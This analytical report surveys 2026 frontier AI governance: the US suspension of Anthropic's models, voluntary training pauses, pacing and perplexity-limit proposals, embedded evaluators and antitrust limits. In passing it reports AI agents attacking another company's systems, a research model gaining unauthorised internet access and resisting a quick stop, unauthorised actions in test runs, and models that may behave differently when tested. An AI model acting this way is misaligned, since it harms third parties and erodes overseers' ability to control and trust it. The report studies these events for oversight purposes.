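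On 12 June the government blocked access to two models without such a process. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to make sure it complied.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, apparently from Amazon, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. It restored Fable on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

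While Fable was offline, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. A wider release followed in July. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to agree to the request, but the government had just taken a rival's best product off the market.

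The liberal Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both argue that this amounts to licensing. That seems a fair description of those few weeks. But it is a poor form of licensing, because a developer can't read the standard it has to meet, and officials could favour one company over another without outsiders knowing.

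### Who should have decided

Critics of the April decision object that a private company chose who could use the model to defend themselves. Anthropic's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, so their smaller competitors had to do without the model. Organisations that Anthropic left out could not appeal to a public body. Because companies repair their own code fairly quickly, giving more of them access might have done more good than sending thousands of reports to overworked volunteers, though it would also have made further leaks more likely.

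In Anthropic's defence, no American agency had clear authority to decide on the release. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a statute, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review considers export-control law a strained basis even for what the government did in June. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models until August. If Anthropic had waited for a government decision, it would have had to either withhold the model even from defenders or release it to everyone.

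The argument that governments lacked the knowledge is less convincing, because the AI Security Institute tested Mythos competently within weeks. The executive order relies on the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. Few organisations of that kind were among Anthropic's first partners. Anthropic had the authority to choose its partners, but it could have published its criteria and asked public agencies to propose some of the partners.

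The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a different complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and says it is simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The British tests are some evidence against him, because Mythos clearly led in April, though they mostly measured attacks on networks. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. Schneier's complaints that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details are better supported. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but readers then had to trust a severity rating that maintainers later judged too high.

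A company's warning about its own model can be accurate even if it is also good marketing, and independent tests are the best way to check. Such tests of Claude Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's main claim about the model's abilities more than the company's headline counts of serious flaws.

Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. The executive order instead gave the NSA the central decision of which models to treat as dangerous. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replied in August that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

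## AI developers that slowed their own work in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a finished model. In the second half of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed the training of new models, although no law required them to. The delays lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work. Google, meanwhile, released four models in about five weeks that autumn. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now want limits that would bind their rivals too, but American developers might break antitrust law by agreeing to such limits among themselves.

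### OpenAI's two pauses

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed lesser incidents. Later in July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

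OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on models it was preparing for release. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI attributed the pause to the July attack and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. It also acknowledged that the risks of testing models internally grow as the models improve, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The pause didn't delay Astra for long; OpenAI launched it around the start of September, according to the newsletter writer Mink.

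The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop that model's run, but a new central system can stop one within 35 seconds, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

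OpenAI resumed training without internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that the job is safe. OpenAI also reviews each model before its staff can use it and again before release.

On 28 September OpenAI postponed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model did not quite meet the company's standard. Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất* notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI may therefore have had political as well as technical reasons for the delay.

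Both training pauses came after OpenAI's own controls failed. The company had to repair those controls in any case, so the pauses are weaker evidence that it is willing to give up an advantage than a delay without an accident would be.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says no security incident or credible fear of one prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November along with two other measures:

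| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay, from November to at least January | Anthropic's next frontier model | Smaller research projects |
| Hold on general releases | New frontier models, until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse | Models already on sale |
| 14-day waiting period, as an experiment | Use of a newly trained frontier model to develop more capable ones | Safety research, and the use of older models |

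The hold on releases did not affect Anthropic's latest products. The company had launched Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations on 9 November, three weeks before the hold began. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.

### What the rest of the industry did

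*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was among the executives who endorsed versions of Amodei's September proposal within hours of its publication. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It may have tested all four carefully, but the number of releases gives no sign that it slowed down.

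Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models too. Ten days after calling for a slower pace, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," an Anthropic manager told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to pace itself, because it could have followed a faster schedule than almost any it chose.

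### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the July attack, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

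The essay proposed three steps. Frontier developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls on chips. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

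In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turned to legislation. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and other reports describe five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
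4. A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build a more capable one.
5. Developers could not train or deploy more capable systems until they met matching safety standards.

The waiting period, the most specific of these, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each new generation of model. If the newest model can't help build its successor for the first 90 days, the cycle grows to at most 210 days, 75% longer. If AI later cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait could stretch the cycle to 120 days, four times as long. The rule therefore slows development by a larger proportion when AI is doing most of the work.

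A 90-day wait limits a chain of models that each help build the next to about four generations a year. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26. That gives researchers some time to study a new model, but it would do little to stop a very fast chain.

Someone would also have to decide which models count as frontier models and which research counts as safety work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable, so a developer could label the research as either safety or capabilities work.

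thezvi doubts that the required risk assessments would bind a company that only wanted to satisfy the letter of the law. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document.

### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown on 6 September, six days before Amodei did. He wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory, but did not say what should trigger a slowdown or how long it should last. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed a way to measure when developers should stop.

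Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over a large body of text is the log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better predictions. The table gives OpenAI's figures. The second column converts each one into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

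| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A later model began solving long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects major new abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none will exceed until researchers reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. He expects reading a model's written reasoning to become less reliable, and one such milestone would be a replacement for that method.

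A shared number would be easier to check than a promise to be careful, but different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 160, its loss per token is 0.65, so it appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70 while the first company is still well short of it. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as everyone used the same text.

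Pachocki lists other weaknesses, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports. The most serious is that teaching a model to reason at length makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could stay within the limit and put its effort into reasoning instead, so the "other measurements" would matter a great deal. Even so, perplexity may be better than a limit on computing power alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who prefers it because developers are learning to get more from the same amount of computing. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

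OpenAI also gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its scores. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, such openness makes mutual restraint easier.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have sped up for different reasons, which may call for different remedies. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that perhaps 80% of the increase came from AI doing AI research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes its own faster progress mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. If both accounts are right, a waiting period would slow Anthropic more than OpenAI, while a common limit would apply regardless of how a company made its gains.

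### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI then made a similar commitment. By the end of November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

METR's study of Anthropic's progress gave the public an independent estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers can't check the estimate.

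The companies also choose their evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year, out of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but the people who manage it might be reluctant to upset Anthropic.

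METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine objects that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This is a reason to want more than one evaluator, though METR's finding that AI was rapidly speeding up Anthropic's research did not help the company, which was promising to slow down.

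An evaluator also needs someone to report to. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) repeats his objection that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, which would address both his objection and the conflict of interest.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

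Any company can slow down by itself, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts apply one of two tests. If an agreement fixes prices or limits output and isn't part of any wider cooperation, it is illegal per se, meaning that a court won't consider whether it did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

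A promise not to train models beyond a certain level closely resembles a limit on output, and safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional body's ban on members competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

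The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do:

| Action | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A company slows down by itself | Lawful under Section 1, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share safety research but set their own timetables | Usually lawful |
| Companies agree on testing standards | Depends on the effects, including whether the standards shut out smaller rivals |
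| Companies agree on a maximum pace or capability | May be illegal per se |
| Companies jointly ask Congress to limit everyone's pace | Generally lawful |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection for joint research and standard-setting. Courts must judge projects it covers under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages. The act probably wouldn't protect a bare promise to slow down.

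For this reason, Amodei asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to create an antitrust exemption. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. But several thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan.

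A letter seems a sensible first step for shared tests and incident reports. It would be less useful for a common limit on capability, because it wouldn't stop states or private companies from suing. A law that set the limit directly would be safer for the companies, and fairer to everyone else because the companies would not be writing their own rules in private. OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements, but says it will also develop standards with other developers "with or without government support".

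### Trump, China and the critics

President Trump dismissed pacing in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese developers would not have to obey an American waiting period, and they released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months at most. If the wait delayed every American generation by its full length and China kept up its current pace, a 90-day wait would use up a six-month lead in two generations, and a 60-day wait would use up a 12-month lead in six generations. These are worst cases, because developers can keep working during the wait, but they show why Amodei combines his proposal with tighter export controls.

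Other critics suspect that Anthropic is protecting its business. The American Conservative argues that the rules would create a cartel, because established companies can afford to comply and newcomers can't. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. But an X user quoted by Freedom Bunker thinks Anthropic missed its own schedule and wants the law to make its rivals wait. Being ahead and running late can't both be the main explanation for Anthropic's position.

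The cartel argument is strong against a private agreement or tests that only large companies can afford. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would bind the leaders while companies behind them could catch up. Anthropic had already disclosed the missed schedule in its share prospectus in late October, reporting a delay of more than a month and giving protection against theft as the reason. It therefore didn't invent the safety explanation for the November essay, though outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready on time.

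Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the large AI companies of joining a "hype train" over recursive self-improvement. METR's finding is some evidence against him because it came from outside the industry, but improving models twice as fast is still far from having models that build their successors alone.

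Supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses people, object that pacing does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would make such a ban permanent, and Casar called for it again after Amodei's second essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts also think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

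They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether anyone can learn to control such systems. Slower progress gives researchers time to learn how if it's possible, but only postpones the disaster if it isn't. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. As thezvi points out, he doesn't explain why he believes this or how the company would find out it was wrong.

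### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that these models were far stronger than anything on sale and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

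The sources were anonymous, and nobody has published a survey showing how many employees agree with them. But their account fits what the companies have done. Anthropic held back new releases, and OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could delay its releases.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would keep the models away from criminals, but it wouldn't remove the risk of losing control of them, since the July attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A developer could also use a secret model to build a stronger one while outsiders knew less about both. Anthropic likewise said in its reply that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

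### Who can make a company hold back

Several people told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Both companies have unusual structures that are supposed to prevent this.

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change as long as OpenAI met certain conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' profits and consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

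These are stronger powers over safety than most boards have, but they have gaps. The conditions specifically mention halting releases, while the greatest danger in 2026 came during testing. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at first, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the August pause as the company's own decision, so the public has little idea how the committee would use its powers against him.

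Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This requirement protects directors who choose a costly delay, but it does little to force them to delay, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

A trust gives Anthropic's mission more support. In 2023, the company said that trustees with no financial stake would gain the right to elect a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees also can't act quickly, because replacing a director takes much longer than starting a training run.

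Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November added another source of pressure. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, and its prospectus described continuous, overlapping releases as essential to staying at the frontier. Eleven days later it announced the hold on releases. Its shares rose about 9% that day to more than $100, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

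Investors evidently didn't panic, but one day's trading is weak evidence that they will tolerate restraint. They already knew about the training delay from the prospectus, and other news may have moved the price. They might react differently if a delay lasted a year and a competitor took Anthropic's customers. If the share price fell, managers and staff who own shares would lose money too. But a listed company has to tell investors about important delays and risks, so the public may learn more than it did before the listing.

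Employees may have more immediate influence than either board, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned and accused them of "gambling with our lives". The same week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other developers. Altman may not have been responding to Coxon, since he had already spoken to White House officials about pacing in July.

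### What the delays cost and what they achieved

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up nearly half its lead. But work that starts six weeks late may finish less than six weeks late, and the company could use its chips and staff for other work in the meantime. Outsiders can't estimate the lost revenue until Anthropic and its rivals release their next models. OpenAI's pauses added up to about 25 days and were only partial, so they probably cost less.

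Anthropic says it used the slowdown to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. OpenAI now trains frontier models offline and can stop them much faster.

These are real precautions, but most of them show effort rather than results. Anthropic has not shown how many of the 18,000 issues an attacker could have used, and there is no evidence yet that its next model will be better aligned. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI models in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. A much lower rate for the next model in the same tests would be better evidence than the number of staff who changed jobs,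 provided the model didn't realise it was being tested.

The delays were also short compared with the acceleration they were meant to offset. If Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as before, it makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of that year, it would still make nearly 1.8 years' worth at the old rate. Safety research would have to go almost 80% faster than before to keep up.

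The effect on competitors has been mixed. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to evaluators, which supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's September essay, and Google has shown no comparable restraint in its releases.

Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to start training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. Anthropic can make that decision without a regulator's approval, and its rivals don't have to wait for it.
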